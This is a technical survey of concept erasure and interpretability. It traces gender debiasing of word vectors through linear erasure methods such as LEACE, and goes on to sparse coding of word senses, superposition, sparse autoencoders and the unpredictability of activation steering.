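If vectors that point in different directions can steer the same trait equally well, deleting one of them may leave the others in place. Researchers ran into this problem with word vectors before anyone steered a large language model. Their main test case was gender. A well-known 2016 attempt to remove it seemed to succeed, but other researchers later found that some gender information remained.

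### Neutralising and equalising

In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016), Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues wanted to remove gender stereotypes from word2vec vectors trained on Google News while keeping the difference between "king" and "queen". Single word pairs gave unreliable directions, partly because words have other meanings. "Man" is also a verb, and one can "grandfather" a regulation. So they took the differences between the words in ten pairs, such as she–he and mother–father, and used the direction $g$ along which those differences varied most.

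Their main method, hard debiasing, has two steps. Neutralising deletes the component along $g$ from every word that has no gender by definition, then scales the word back to length one. Equalising takes pairs that should keep their gender, such as "grandmother" and "grandfather", replaces their components outside $g$ with the average of the two, and places the words symmetrically on either side of zero along $g$. "Babysit", which started much closer to "grandmother", is then equally close to both. But equalising also removes what distinguished "grandfather" as a verb. Someone also has to decide which words have a gender by definition. Bolukbasi and colleagues chose 218 with the help of a dictionary and trained a classifier to extend the list to 6,449 of the three million entries.

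To test the result, they generated the 150 word pairs that best matched she–he and asked ten crowd workers in the United States about each. At least half of the workers judged 19% of the pairs to be gender stereotypes before debiasing and 6% afterwards. The number of appropriate pairs stayed about the same, as did accuracy on a standard analogy test, at 57.0%. The answer to "he is to doctor as she is to what?" changed from "nurse" to "physician", although the search could not return "doctor" in either case.

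The drop from 19% to 6% is weaker evidence than it seems, because the evaluation measured bias only along the direction the method had removed. Two neutralised words no longer differ along $g$, so a pair such as nurse–surgeon can't match the she–he direction, whatever else the vectors contain.

Bolukbasi and colleagues knew that gender could also affect how neutral words relate to each other, which they called indirect bias. "Receptionist", for instance, was closer to "softball" than to "football". They measured how much of the similarity between two words $w$ and $v$ disappears when the gender component does:

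$$\beta(w, v) = \frac{w \cdot v - \cos(w_\perp, v_\perp)}{w \cdot v}$$

Here $w_\perp$ is $w$ without its component along the gender direction $g$, and $\beta$ is the share of two words' similarity that disappears when $g$ is removed. For "receptionist" and "softball", $\beta$ was 67%, and debiasing moved "receptionist" down the list of occupations closest to "softball". But after neutralising, $\beta$ is zero for every pair of neutral words, even if they still cluster by gender.

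### The gender information that stayed

Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, introduced a measure that doesn't need a gender direction. Their Word Embedding Association Test adapts the Implicit Association Test, which psychologists use to detect associations that people may not report or even notice. The word-vector version asks whether a word $w$ is closer on average to the words in set $A$ or to those in set $B$:

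$$s(w, A, B) = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a \in A}\cos(w, a) - \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{b \in B}\cos(w, b)$$

The test compares the average of $s$ for two sets of target words. A typical version measures whether female names such as Amy and Lisa are closer to "home" and "wedding", relative to "salary" and "office", than male names such as John and Paul are. Shuffling the target words between the two sets many times shows how often chance alone would produce an equally large difference. Caliskan and colleagues used GloVe vectors to reproduce known human associations, from harmless ones about insects and flowers to prejudices about race and gender.

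A small example shows how such associations can survive the removal of a gender direction. Suppose the first of three coordinates represents gender, with negative values for female:

- nurse (−0.6, 0.8, 0)
- receptionist (−0.5, 0.85, 0.1)
- captain (0.6, 0, 0.8)

Nurse and receptionist have a cosine similarity of 0.99, and nurse and captain have one of −0.36. Deleting the first coordinate, which represents gender, leaves nurse at (0.8, 0), receptionist at (0.85, 0.1) and captain at (0, 0.8). Nurse and captain are now at right angles, but nurse and receptionist still have a similarity of 0.99. None of the words has a gender component any more, but anyone who knows that "receptionist" was on the female side can guess that "nurse" was too. The indirect bias $\beta$ between nurse and receptionist is about zero even before the deletion.

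Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, showed that this happens with real vectors. They tested hard debiasing and GN-GloVe, a method that trains new vectors with most of the gender information in the last coordinate, so that it can be dropped. They first took the 500 words furthest toward each end of the original gender direction, excluding words that are gendered by definition, and had a program sort these 1,000 words into two clusters without gender labels. Next, they trained a nonlinear classifier on 1,000 strongly biased words and tested it on 4,000 others. Finally, they checked whether an occupation's original bias still predicted how many of its roughly 100 nearest neighbours had originally been on the male side.

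| Test | Hard debiasing: before | After | GN-GloVe: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters that match gender | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Classifier accuracy | 98.25% | 88.88% | 98.65% | 96.53% |
| Correlation of bias with male neighbours | 0.747 | 0.606 | 0.820 | 0.792 |

Chance is 50% for the first two tests. A word's "gender" here means whether it originally lay toward "he" or "she" on the he–she direction, so the classifier was recovering information about the deleted component from the rest of the vector. The results of all three gender association tests also stayed statistically significant after hard debiasing. The clustering and classification tests used the most strongly biased words, so gender is probably harder to recover for a typical word.

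Gonen and Goldberg conclude that the gender direction is a way to measure a word's gender association but "does not determine it". They worry less about offensive analogies than about systems such as a program that screens job applications. The program could learn to prefer men by relying on stereotypically male words in the applications, without using "he" or "she".

Kresin, Dieffi and Caspi (2026), in *What Does Debiasing Really Remove?*, confirmed the pattern for GloVe, word2vec and fastText by removing more and more principal components of the gender differences. The first component accounted for about 48% of the variance. Removing it brought the average projection onto the gender direction close to zero, which follows almost by definition. The association test score fell more slowly and sometimes rose again as they removed further components. The vectors also moved further from their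 original positions and lost more of their original neighbours. Removing more components is therefore a poor way to weaken the associations without damaging the rest of the vectors.

### Removing everything a linear classifier can find

The next methods learned the directions from labelled data. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection, which trains a linear classifier to predict gender, deletes the direction the classifier used, and trains a new classifier on what is left. It repeats this until new classifiers do no better than guessing. The goal is linear guarding, meaning that no linear classifier can predict the concept better than a rule that ignores the vector.

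On GloVe vectors, a linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-biased from female-biased words fell from 100% to 49.3% after 35 rounds of removing learned directions. The words also stopped clustering by gender, and the three association tests no longer gave significant results. Removing ten learned directions lowered the accuracy of a linear classifier to 54.4%, compared with 80.7% after removing ten hand-picked directions from gendered word pairs. The bias of words' neighbours changed less, and its correlation with an occupation's original bias fell only from 0.852 to 0.734.

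Ravfogel and colleagues concluded that gender occupies dozens to hundreds of directions. However, *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) hid gender from linear classifiers about as well with a single projection, which removes the difference between the average male-biased and the average female-biased vector. This projection also changed the neighbours of randomly chosen words less than removing many directions did.

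In the toy example, the remaining vectors average (0.825, 0.05) for the two female-biased words and (0, 0.8) for captain. Deleting the direction between these averages, (0.825, −0.75), leaves one number per word:

- nurse 0.54
- captain 0.59
- receptionist 0.65

The female-biased words now average 0.59, the same as "captain". No single cut-off classifies more than two of the three words correctly, which is no better than always guessing "female".

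*LEACE* (2023) proves in general that a concept is linearly guarded exactly when all its classes have the same average vector. The proof that equal averages are sufficient is short. Training normally minimises a convex loss, a penalty whose graph curves upward like a bowl. With such a loss, a linear classifier's average penalty on a class is at least as high as it would be if every example sat at the class average. If all the classes share the same average, a classifier that ignores the vector and always gives the output for that average does at least as well.

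The theorem also helps explain why the iterative method needs so many rounds. The direction that best separates two classes is usually not the difference between their averages, so deleting it leaves the averages unequal, and the next classifier can use the remaining difference. The number of rounds therefore reflects the choice of direction more than the number of dimensions gender occupies. Similarly, researchers found that steering with the difference of means changed behaviour more than steering with a probe's weights.

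Many edits make the averages equal, and LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is the one that moves the vectors least in mean squared distance. For a vector $x$ with overall average $\mu$, it computes

$$r(x) = x - W^{+} P\, W (x - \mu)$$

The matrix $W$ rescales the data so that they vary equally in every direction, $P$ picks out the part correlated with the concept, and $W^{+}$ undoes the rescaling. For a yes-or-no concept, $P$ covers at most one direction. To erase information about 18 parts of speech from the language model BERT, LEACE removed 17 dimensions, while 20 rounds of the iterative method removed 360 and still left some of the information readable. This is a fairly clear case of cumulative progress, since each method addressed a specific weakness of an earlier one and the last came with a proof.

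### Limits of the guarantee

The proof covers only linear classifiers. In the toy example, the rule "female unless the number is between 0.56 and 0.62" still classifies all three words correctly. After 35 rounds of iterative projection, a small neural network recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy, although a linear classifier was at chance. The type of nonlinear classifier that Gonen and Goldberg had used was also at chance, so one nonlinear classifier can fail where another succeeds.

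Newer methods try to remove nonlinear traces as well. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) lets the user choose how many dimensions to keep, and gender became steadily harder to recover from GloVe as fewer were kept. A strong linear signal interfered with removing the rest in a single pass, so a staged version did better. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) tested erased representations of short biographies with three further kinds of classifier. They recovered gender only 0.6 to 3.1 percentage points better than always guessing the more common gender, while 73% to 75% of the professions remained predictable. On another dataset, the margin reached about 7 points. These are good results, but they cover only the classifiers tested. *LEACE* conjectures that no method can hide a concept from every possible nonlinear classifier without damaging the representation, unless one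 knows in detail how the data arose.

Even a linear score can carry information about the erased attribute when both groups have the same average. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that the guarantee concerns the loss, so a score may still rank people by that attribute. Suppose four women score 1, 1, 1 and −3, and four men score −1, −1, −1 and 3. Both groups average zero, so ordinary training would give the score no weight, but a cut-off at zero classifies six of the eight people correctly.

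Making the averages equal over the whole dataset also doesn't guarantee that they are equal within a subgroup. For example, a coordinate could be 1 for female nurses and male surgeons and −1 for male nurses and female surgeons. If the four groups are the same size, women and men both average zero, but among nurses the coordinate always reveals gender. This matters for fairness, which often depends on how a system treats women and men in the same profession.

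The biographies show how much this can matter. A linear classifier predicted professions from BERT's representations, and the bias measure was the typical gap between women and men in how often it recognised their true profession. LEACE cut the gap from 0.198 to 0.084, and accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. But when the researchers retrained the classifier on the erased representations, the gap rose back to 0.158. Ravfogel and colleagues had trained each of their gender classifiers within a single, randomly chosen profession to avoid this kind of leak. Their gap stayed at 0.095 after retraining, down from 0.184, though accuracy fell by almost six points. The two set-ups differ, so the comparison is only rough.

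### Bias in the vectors and bias in applications

People who debias word vectors usually want fairer applications, but it isn't obvious that lowering the vectors' bias score makes applications fairer. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, tested this by making word vectors more or less biased and training systems on each version. One system identified which person a pronoun refers to, a task in which a biased system makes more mistakes when "she" is a farmer. The others detected hate speech in English and Spanish tweets. For each version, the researchers recorded the vectors' association test score and the system's difference in performance between groups.

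No relationship held across tasks, languages and types of vector. For pronouns, the correlation was moderate and positive with word2vec but not significant with fastText. For gender bias in Spanish hate speech detection, it was never positive. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues left out methods that project away a gender direction because, given Gonen and Goldberg's results, they expected those methods to change the score without changing the applications.

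Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, objected that the two measures often concerned different biases. For example, one of the association tests covered mathematics and the arts, while the pronoun task covered occupations. When they took the test words from the application's own data, they found moderate to high correlations with some measures of application bias but little or none with others. The mismatch explains part of the earlier result. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) found a similar dependence on the choice of data in language models. An internal measure of gender bias that had correlated strongly with bias in a task lost that correlation ($r^2 = 0.025$) when computed on a different dataset.

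A bias score can predict behaviour on closely related text, but a lower score is weak evidence that a system has become fairer in general. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) still lists the gap between internal scores and behaviour as an open problem in its review of language model bias.

### Erasing concepts from language models

Deleting a direction from a language model's activations can also leave part of the concept in place. When Tigges and colleagues deleted the direction they had found for sentiment, the model kept about a quarter of its above-chance accuracy at classifying the sentiment of reviews.

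Concept scrubbing, also from *LEACE*, erases a concept at each layer in turn. It fits each eraser to activations already changed by the earlier ones, because erasers fitted to the original model might miss what the changed model computes. *LEACE* tests this on parts of speech, partly to find out how much language models rely on them. The paper measures prediction error in bits per byte of text, where lower is better, and compares the LEACE method with SAL, an older method that also guarantees linear guarding.

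| What they removed from LLaMA-7B | Prediction error |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.69 |
| Random directions, as many as for parts of speech | 0.69 |
| Parts of speech, with LEACE | 1.73 |
| Parts of speech, with SAL | 3.24 |

The older method left LLaMA-7B performing worse than a model using only token frequencies, which would score 2.90. Both methods hide parts of speech from linear classifiers, but they did very different amounts of damage. A drop in performance after an erasure can therefore come partly from the loss of other information that the method destroyed.

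Methods that aim to remove what a model knows about a topic by editing its weights face a harder test, because someone can train the model further. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) reports that models can relearn erased knowledge, partly because existing methods concentrate on the feed-forward networks and leave information about the concept in the token embeddings, the model's table of word vectors. Adding embedding edits to existing methods reduced the accuracy that models regained through relearning by up to 33% across 18 concepts. The added edits also made the model's text less coherent, mainly around a small set of tokens that belong mostly to the erased concept.

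### Attributes that move with the target

Erasure reduces accuracy most when the unwanted concept and the useful one are correlated in the data. Ravfogel and colleagues trained a classifier to predict the sentiment of tweets and then removed information about whether the writer used African American or Standard American English. When the two dialects were equally common among happy and sad tweets, accuracy barely changed, from 0.76 to 0.75. When 80% of the happy tweets were in African American English and 80% of the sad ones in Standard American English, accuracy fell from 0.84 to 0.67, and the gap between the two groups shrank from 0.45 to 0.15. In such data, dialect and sentiment predict each other, so removing one removes some of the other. Part of the lost accuracy may also have come from using dialect as a shortcut, which erasure was meant to prevent.

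Suppressing a concept by subtracting a steering vector has similar side effects, and Braun expects them to grow with steering strength when the direction overlaps with other features. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measures them systematically in two Gemma 3 models and one Qwen2.5 model. The paper steers one behaviour at a time, at strengths that don't spoil the text, and records how each of 67 behaviours responds in a table with a row for each steered behaviour and a column for each measured one. It also uses prompts chosen to give the other behaviours a chance to appear. A test with only prompts about the target could easily miss a side effect, just as the she–he analogies missed the remaining clusters of gendered words.

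Subtracting a concept's direction occasionally strengthens the concept. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) describes directions in the outputs of attention heads that detect a concept well but suppress it when added. Subtracting such a direction lowers the probe score, as the arithmetic requires, but makes the concept more prominent in the model's output. Anyone who checked only the probe score would think the concept had been suppressed.

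## Can one direction stand for one meaning?

A word embedding gives "bank" a single vector, learned from some texts about loans and others about rivers. This causes problems when someone treats the vector as having one meaning. Bolukbasi and colleagues, for example, found that the verb sense of "man" had mixed into their gender direction. Activations depend on context, so they largely avoid this problem, but a single neuron or direction inside a language model can still respond to several unrelated things. In both cases, researchers tried to fix the problem by rewriting each vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary.

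### Several senses in one vector

Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, worked out what happens to a word's senses when they share a vector. In their model of text, a topic vector $c$ drifts slowly, and the probability of word $w$ at any point is proportional to $\exp(c \cdot v_w)$. The likeliest words are therefore those whose vectors point toward the current topic. They proved that in such a text every word's vector is approximately

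$$v_w \approx A\,\bar{u}_w$$

where $\bar{u}_w$ averages the vectors of the words around $w$ over all its occurrences, and $A$ is a matrix that is the same for every word. The matrix mainly shrinks the directions of very common words such as "the" and "with". The plain context averages had a cosine similarity of only about 0.58 with real GloVe vectors. After multiplication by $A$, the similarity was at least 0.94, even for words that played no part in fitting $A$.

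The result about senses follows in one step. Suppose that a share $p$ of the occurrences of "bank" concern money and the rest concern rivers. The average context of "bank" is then $p$ times the money average plus $1-p$ times the river average, and multiplying by a matrix preserves sums:

$$v_{\text{bank}} \approx p\,v_{\text{money}} + (1-p)\,v_{\text{river}}$$

Here $v_{\text{money}}$ is the vector "bank" would have if someone had labelled every occurrence and trained a separate vector for each sense. If the two sense vectors have length one and are at right angles, and four occurrences in seven concern money, the sum is (4/7, 3/7). Scaling it to length one gives

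$$\text{bank} = 0.8\,\text{money} + 0.6\,\text{river}$$

So "bank" has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with one sense and 0.6 with the other, although the two senses are unrelated. If nine in ten occurrences were about money, the similarity would be 0.99 with the money sense and 0.11 with the river sense, and the river sense would hardly affect the word's nearest neighbours.

To test whether an ambiguous word's vector is a mixture of its sense vectors, Arora and colleagues merged random pairs of words into single made-up words throughout Wikipedia and trained vectors for them. The new vectors had a cosine similarity with the predicted mixtures of about 0.9 with ten pairs and above 0.7 with 30,000 pairs, which covered about 90% of the vocabulary. For real ambiguous words, they built a vector for each sense from dictionary definitions and example sentences. The word's own vector had an average cosine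 similarity of 0.72 to 0.76 with the nearest combination of its sense vectors, so the combination accounts for only a little over half of the vector's squared length. Some of the gap may arise because each sense vector was built from only about a paragraph of text.

### Recovering the senses

Knowing that a vector is a sum doesn't tell us what the parts are. The vector (0.8, 0.6) is 0.8 money plus 0.6 river, but it is also a sum of countless other pairs of directions. Arora and colleagues therefore used the rest of the vocabulary. If the money sense of "bank" points the same way as "loan" and "deposit", one direction can help to rebuild all three words. They looked for directions $A_1, \dots, A_m$ that rebuild every word vector as accurately as possible,

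$$\min \sum_w \Big\| v_w - \sum_{j=1}^{m} \alpha_{w,j} A_j \Big\|^2$$

with at most $k$ of the coefficients $\alpha_{w,j}$ different from zero for each word. This is sparse coding, a method already familiar in neuroscience and image processing. The best settings were $k = 5$ and about 2,000 directions, which they called atoms of discourse, for vectors with 300 dimensions. They chose the number of atoms by running the search several times from random starting points. Many atoms came back in nearly the same place, and merging the duplicates from different runs left a dictionary of about the same size.

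The words nearest the five atoms for "tie" were "trousers" and "blouse"; "season" and "teams"; "scoreline" and "goalless"; "wires" and "cables"; and "operatic" and "soprano". The last atom is a mistake, and the method often got the last one or two wrong. It gave every word five atoms, so a word with two senses necessarily got some that matched no sense.

A harder test used 200 ambiguous words with 704 senses, each described by eight related words. A program or person saw a word and 20 of these descriptions and had to pick out the word's true senses. When the program chose four descriptions, 65% of its choices were right and it found 75% of the true senses, about as well as graduate students who weren't native English speakers did. This score doesn't test the atoms alone, because the program also used the original word vector. It did so because 2,000 atoms are too few to tell all the senses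 in a dictionary apart.

### Other sparse word vectors, and the first transformers

Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues had proposed applying sparse coding to word vectors a little earlier, in *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations* (2015). They turned vectors of 300 numbers into vectors of 3,000, of which more than 90% were zero. They did this by penalizing the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, rather than fixing how many could be nonzero. To check whether the new dimensions meant anything, they showed people the four words with the highest values on a dimension, plus one word that didn't belong. People picked out the extra word 57% of the time with the original vectors and 71% of the time with the sparse ones, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

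*SPINE* (Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues, 2017) replaced the search for coefficients with a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, applied to word2vec and GloVe vectors. The network maps each word vector to 1,000 hidden units and is trained to rebuild the vector from them, while penalties keep most of the units at zero. People found the intruder in 75% of cases for the word2vec version's dimensions and 68% for the GloVe version's, compared with 26% and 23% for the original vectors. Among the units active for "remote", one grouped "villages" with "huts" and another grouped "button" with "click".

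In the same test, the method of Faruqui and colleagues scored only 42% and 28%, far below the 71% they had reported. They had tested the dimensions on which words varied most, while Subramanian and colleagues picked dimensions at random and used a dictionary of 1,000 entries. The gap suggests that judging a dictionary by selected entries can be misleading.

*Transformer visualization via dictionary learning* (Yun, Chen and colleagues, 2021) explicitly extended Arora and colleagues' use of sparse coding from fixed word vectors to a transformer's activations, learning one dictionary for all the layers of BERT. One entry was active for "left" in every sense at the bottom of the network, mostly for the verb by the second layer, and almost only for the verb by the fourth. A classifier using only this entry's activation told the verb from other uses with a combined precision and recall score of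 96.5%, slightly above the 96.3% of a BERT model trained to label parts of speech. This is strong evidence that the entry stands for the verb, but it concerns one word that the researchers chose as an illustration. Other entries were active for longer patterns, such as several adjectives in a row or a measurement followed by its conversion, as in "56 inches (140 cm)".

### More features than dimensions

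Meanwhile, people studying image classifiers had noticed that many neurons each respond to several unrelated things. Elhage and colleagues proposed superposition as an explanation. In superposition, a network can store more features than it has dimensions because the features' directions overlap. This works only if the features are sparse, meaning that few are present at once.

"Toy Models of Superposition" describes tiny networks trained to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important, at right angles, and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

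Sparsity matters because features that are present together can interfere with each other. If a network represents five features as the directions of a regular pentagon, neighbouring directions have a cosine similarity of 0.31 and all other pairs have −0.81. When only feature 1 is present, with strength 1, the readings are 1 for feature 1, 0.31 for each neighbour and −0.81 for the other two. Subtracting 0.31 and setting negative results to zero leaves 0.69 for feature 1 and zero for the rest, so the network correctly detects only feature 1. When features 1 and 3 are both present at that strength, each has a reading of 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, which becomes zero after the same steps. Feature 2, which lies between them, has a reading of 0.62 and stays positive, so the network detects only feature 2, which is absent.

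In larger spaces the overlaps can be much smaller, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Still, Elhage and colleagues warned that superposition makes cosine similarity unreliable, since unrelated features can have positive dot products. They also said it was very unclear how far their results apply to real networks.

The word "superposition" covers two different situations. The word vector for "bank" averages over many contexts, so it always contains both senses, in proportions that reflect how common they are in the training text, even when the current text is clearly about rivers. Features overlap in an activation because there are too few dimensions to keep them separate, and their proportions are supposed to reflect what is present in the current text.

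### Sparse autoencoders

Elhage and colleagues suggested finding the hidden directions by sparse coding, but expected it to be a huge engineering problem for large models. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic did it with a sparse autoencoder on a one-layer transformer. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, did the same with small models of several layers. Their network turns an activation $x$ into a list of coefficients $c$ and then into a reconstruction $\hat{x}$:

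$$c = \text{ReLU}(Mx + b), \qquad \hat{x} = M^{T}c$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and each row of $M$ is one dictionary direction, scaled to length one. Training minimises

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \alpha \sum_i |c_i|$$

The first term measures the reconstruction error. The second adds up the coefficients, so it is small when few of them are active. The weight $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms.

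In the "bank" example, a dictionary with entries for "money" and "river" reconstructs the word perfectly with coefficients of 0.8 and 0.6, for a penalty of $1.4\alpha$. If the dictionary also has an entry for "bank" itself, a single coefficient of 1 is enough, and the penalty falls to $\alpha$. The loss is therefore lower when one entry represents the mixture than when separate entries represent its parts. Arora and colleagues avoided this by allowing far fewer entries than words, so that words had to share them. A much larger dictionary makes this sharing less necessary.

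Cunningham and colleagues had GPT-4 describe each feature from texts that activate it, then had a second model use the description to predict the feature's activation on other texts. They scored each feature by the correlation between predicted and actual activations. Sparse autoencoder features scored higher than random directions, principal components and single coordinates in the early layers, but this advantage almost disappeared in the last layer. Scores also varied between features, and the first five in one dictionary scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19. Deleting a feature that responds to apostrophes mainly lowered the model's logit for a following "s", so at least some features affect the output in the way their descriptions suggest.

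The reconstructions lost a good deal of information. When the researchers replaced the activations in one layer of a small model with their reconstructions, the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose from 25 to 40. Accuracy also traded off smoothly against sparsity, and no setting stood out as the right one. The researchers took this as some evidence that there is no single correct way to split activations into sparse features.

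In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied the method to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, with dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million features. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and pictures, although the researchers had trained the dictionary only on text. Others responded to sarcasm or to errors in code, and amplifying features changed the model's output in ways that matched what they responded to. Fewer than 300 features were active at a typical token, and together they explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

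### The two programmes compared

| | Word senses | Activations |
|---|---|---|
| What is split up | One fixed vector per word | One vector per token in context |
| Name for a dictionary entry | Atom of discourse | Feature |
| Size of dictionary | About 2,000 | Up to 34 million |
| Active entries | At most 5 per word | Fewer than 300 per token |
| Meaning of a coefficient | How common the sense is | How strongly the feature is present |
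| Finding coefficients | A search for each word | One pass through an encoder |
| Check on meaning | A program picks out the true senses, with people as a comparison | A language model predicts activations |
| Check on effects | None | Deleting or amplifying a feature |

*SPINE* narrows the gap between the columns because it had the encoder and the penalties six years before Cunningham and colleagues. Subramanian and colleagues also tried penalising the sum of the coefficients, but gave it up partly because the penalty is the same whether every unit is active for some words or one unit is at zero for all words. The same problem later appeared on a much larger scale in dictionaries trained on language models. The share of dead features, those never active in a sample of ten million tokens, rose from about 2% in Templeton and colleagues' smallest dictionary to 65% in their largest.

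Later papers cite only some of the earlier work on word vectors. Arora and colleagues cite the 2013 analogies and Faruqui and colleagues as their inspiration, and Yun and colleagues cite both papers on sparse word vectors. Cunningham and colleagues cite Yun and colleagues and the older work in neuroscience, but not Faruqui, Arora or *SPINE*. In their section on related work, Elhage and colleagues trace superposition to the puzzle of neurons with several meanings, without discussing word senses. Templeton and colleagues credit Arora and colleagues with an early form of the idea. The later programme added context, scale and tests of cause and effect, so it was more than a repetition. But researchers who ran into dead units after 2022 could have learned about them from a 2017 paper on word vectors.

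### Splitting, absorption and a change of priorities

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, lists dead features, duplicated features, splitting, absorption and instability across training runs among the failures of sparse autoencoders. Splitting means that one feature in a small dictionary becomes several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. Cunningham and colleagues had already found three separate features for apostrophes, each for a different kind of context. Narrow features can be useful, but if the number of apostrophe features depends on the size of the dictionary, it is weak evidence of how many the model has.

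Absorption is harder to notice. Suppose a model represents "animal" and "dog" by two perpendicular directions of length one, and every text about dogs contains both. A dictionary with one entry for each direction describes a dog with two coefficients of 1, which gives a penalty of $2\alpha$. If the "dog" entry instead points halfway between the two directions, a single coefficient of 1.41 reconstructs the dog just as perfectly, and the penalty falls to $1.41\alpha$. The "animal" entry then stays at zero for dogs but is still active for cats and horses. Someone who labels it from its strongest examples would probably call it "animal" and miss the exception.

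When separate runs produce different dictionaries, it is harder to believe that any one of them lists the model's own features. Arora and colleagues reported a large overlap between runs, which was one of the better reasons to trust their atoms. But their dictionary was thousands of times smaller than the largest modern ones, so the comparison doesn't show that word vectors are easier to decompose.

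Saphra and Wiegreffe add that sparse autoencoders still assume linear, naturally sparse features and inherit many of the objections to probes. In AxBench, a linear probe detected concepts much better than a sparse autoencoder did. Google DeepMind's interpretability team made sparse autoencoders a lower priority in March 2025, after reporting in *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* that linear probes did better at detecting harmful requests. These results are unsurprising, since probes are trained on labelled examples of what researchers are looking for. Sparse autoencoders don't need those labels, so they can find features nobody thought to label.

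Researchers have nevertheless continued to work on sparse autoencoders. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, cites uses that include steering refusals, removing knowledge and building search systems. Elhage and colleagues had a larger hope, still unmet, that a complete list of a model's features would make it possible to rule out behaviour such as deliberate deception. Templeton and colleagues acknowledged that their list was incomplete, even with dictionaries of up to 34 million features. Barez and colleagues now distinguish research that seeks a complete account of a model from more pragmatic research on particular safety tasks.

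### Features that need more than one direction

Some concepts may not have a direction. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels et al., 2024) found that language models arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in circles. Intervening on these circles changed the models' answers to questions such as which day comes two days after Monday, so the models use the circles to answer them.

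A circle needs two dimensions. If the seven days are spaced evenly around one, with Monday at (1, 0), the score along the Monday direction is 1 for Monday and 0.62 for both Sunday and Tuesday, so that score can't distinguish the day before from the day after. Adding a multiple of the Monday direction to "Thursday" doesn't move it to "Friday" either. Moving each day to the next requires a rotation, which adds a different vector to each starting day.

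A sparse autoencoder can hide such a circle. If it has one entry per day, each day needs a single coefficient of 1, which gives a penalty of $\alpha$, the lowest possible for a perfect reconstruction. Describing the days by two perpendicular axes gives a penalty of up to $1.41\alpha$. The loss therefore favours seven apparently separate features, and only the angles between them reveal the order of the week. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) considers the related risk that a larger dictionary might use its extra entries to cover one curved shape, or manifold, more finely instead of finding new features.

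We don't yet know how common such features are. Days and months repeat in a cycle, so we would expect circles for them more than for other concepts, and finding circles there gives little evidence about sentiment or refusal.

### Overlap and the unpredictability of steering

Even if every concept has one direction, overlap between directions makes steering hard to predict. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the fact that a space with $d$ dimensions has at most $d$ mutually perpendicular directions. If a model represents more than $d$ independent concepts, some of their directions must overlap, however we measure angles.

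Take one text and compare its representation with that of a fluent version that expresses the target concept. The difference between the two is the ideal steering vector for that text. Gao and colleagues assume that it is a sum of contributions from several concepts. Suppose the target contributes $p = (0.6, 0.8)$ and another concept contributes $q = (0.6, -0.8)$. The ideal vector is then

$$p + q = (1.2, 0)$$

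The parts of $p$ and $q$ at right angles to this vector, 0.8 and −0.8, cancel out, as such parts always do. A real steering vector comes from many other texts, so it will differ slightly from the ideal one. For example, (1.2, 0.4) and (1.2, −0.4) both have a cosine similarity of 0.95 with the ideal vector. But the first equals $1.25p + 0.75q$ and the second $0.75p + 1.25q$, so the first brings out the target concept and the second its competitor.

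In more dimensions, a steering vector can deviate from the ideal vector in any direction around it. In the cylinder, the ideal vector is the axis, and a plane at right angles to it contains the main directions of deviation. Deviating into some sectors of this plane helps the target concept appear, while deviating into others delays or suppresses it. Cosine similarity measures how far a vector is from the axis, but not which sector it falls in.

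Gao and colleagues argue that knowing the ideal vector and the steering vector isn't enough to predict the sector reliably. If a third concept has the direction (1, 0), then 1.2 times that direction gives the same ideal vector as $p + q$. Two texts can therefore need the same overall change for different reasons, and the same small error can help one and hurt the other. This would explain why Tan and colleagues found that some questions moved the wrong way even when steering worked on average. It also limits Braun's finding that agreement among training examples predicts steerability, because that agreement describes a dataset and not a single text.

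They tested the idea on 100 concepts with Gemma-2B-IT and LLaMA2-7B-Chat. For each test text, they computed the ideal vector and gradually shrank the part of the steering vector perpendicular to it. In Gemma, the target concept then appeared only at higher steering strengths, but the output also stayed coherent up to higher strengths. So the perpendicular part helped produce the concept as well as making the output less coherent. Across pairs of texts for the same concept, similarity between their ideal vectors had almost no correlation (−0.034) with similarity in the steering strength they needed.

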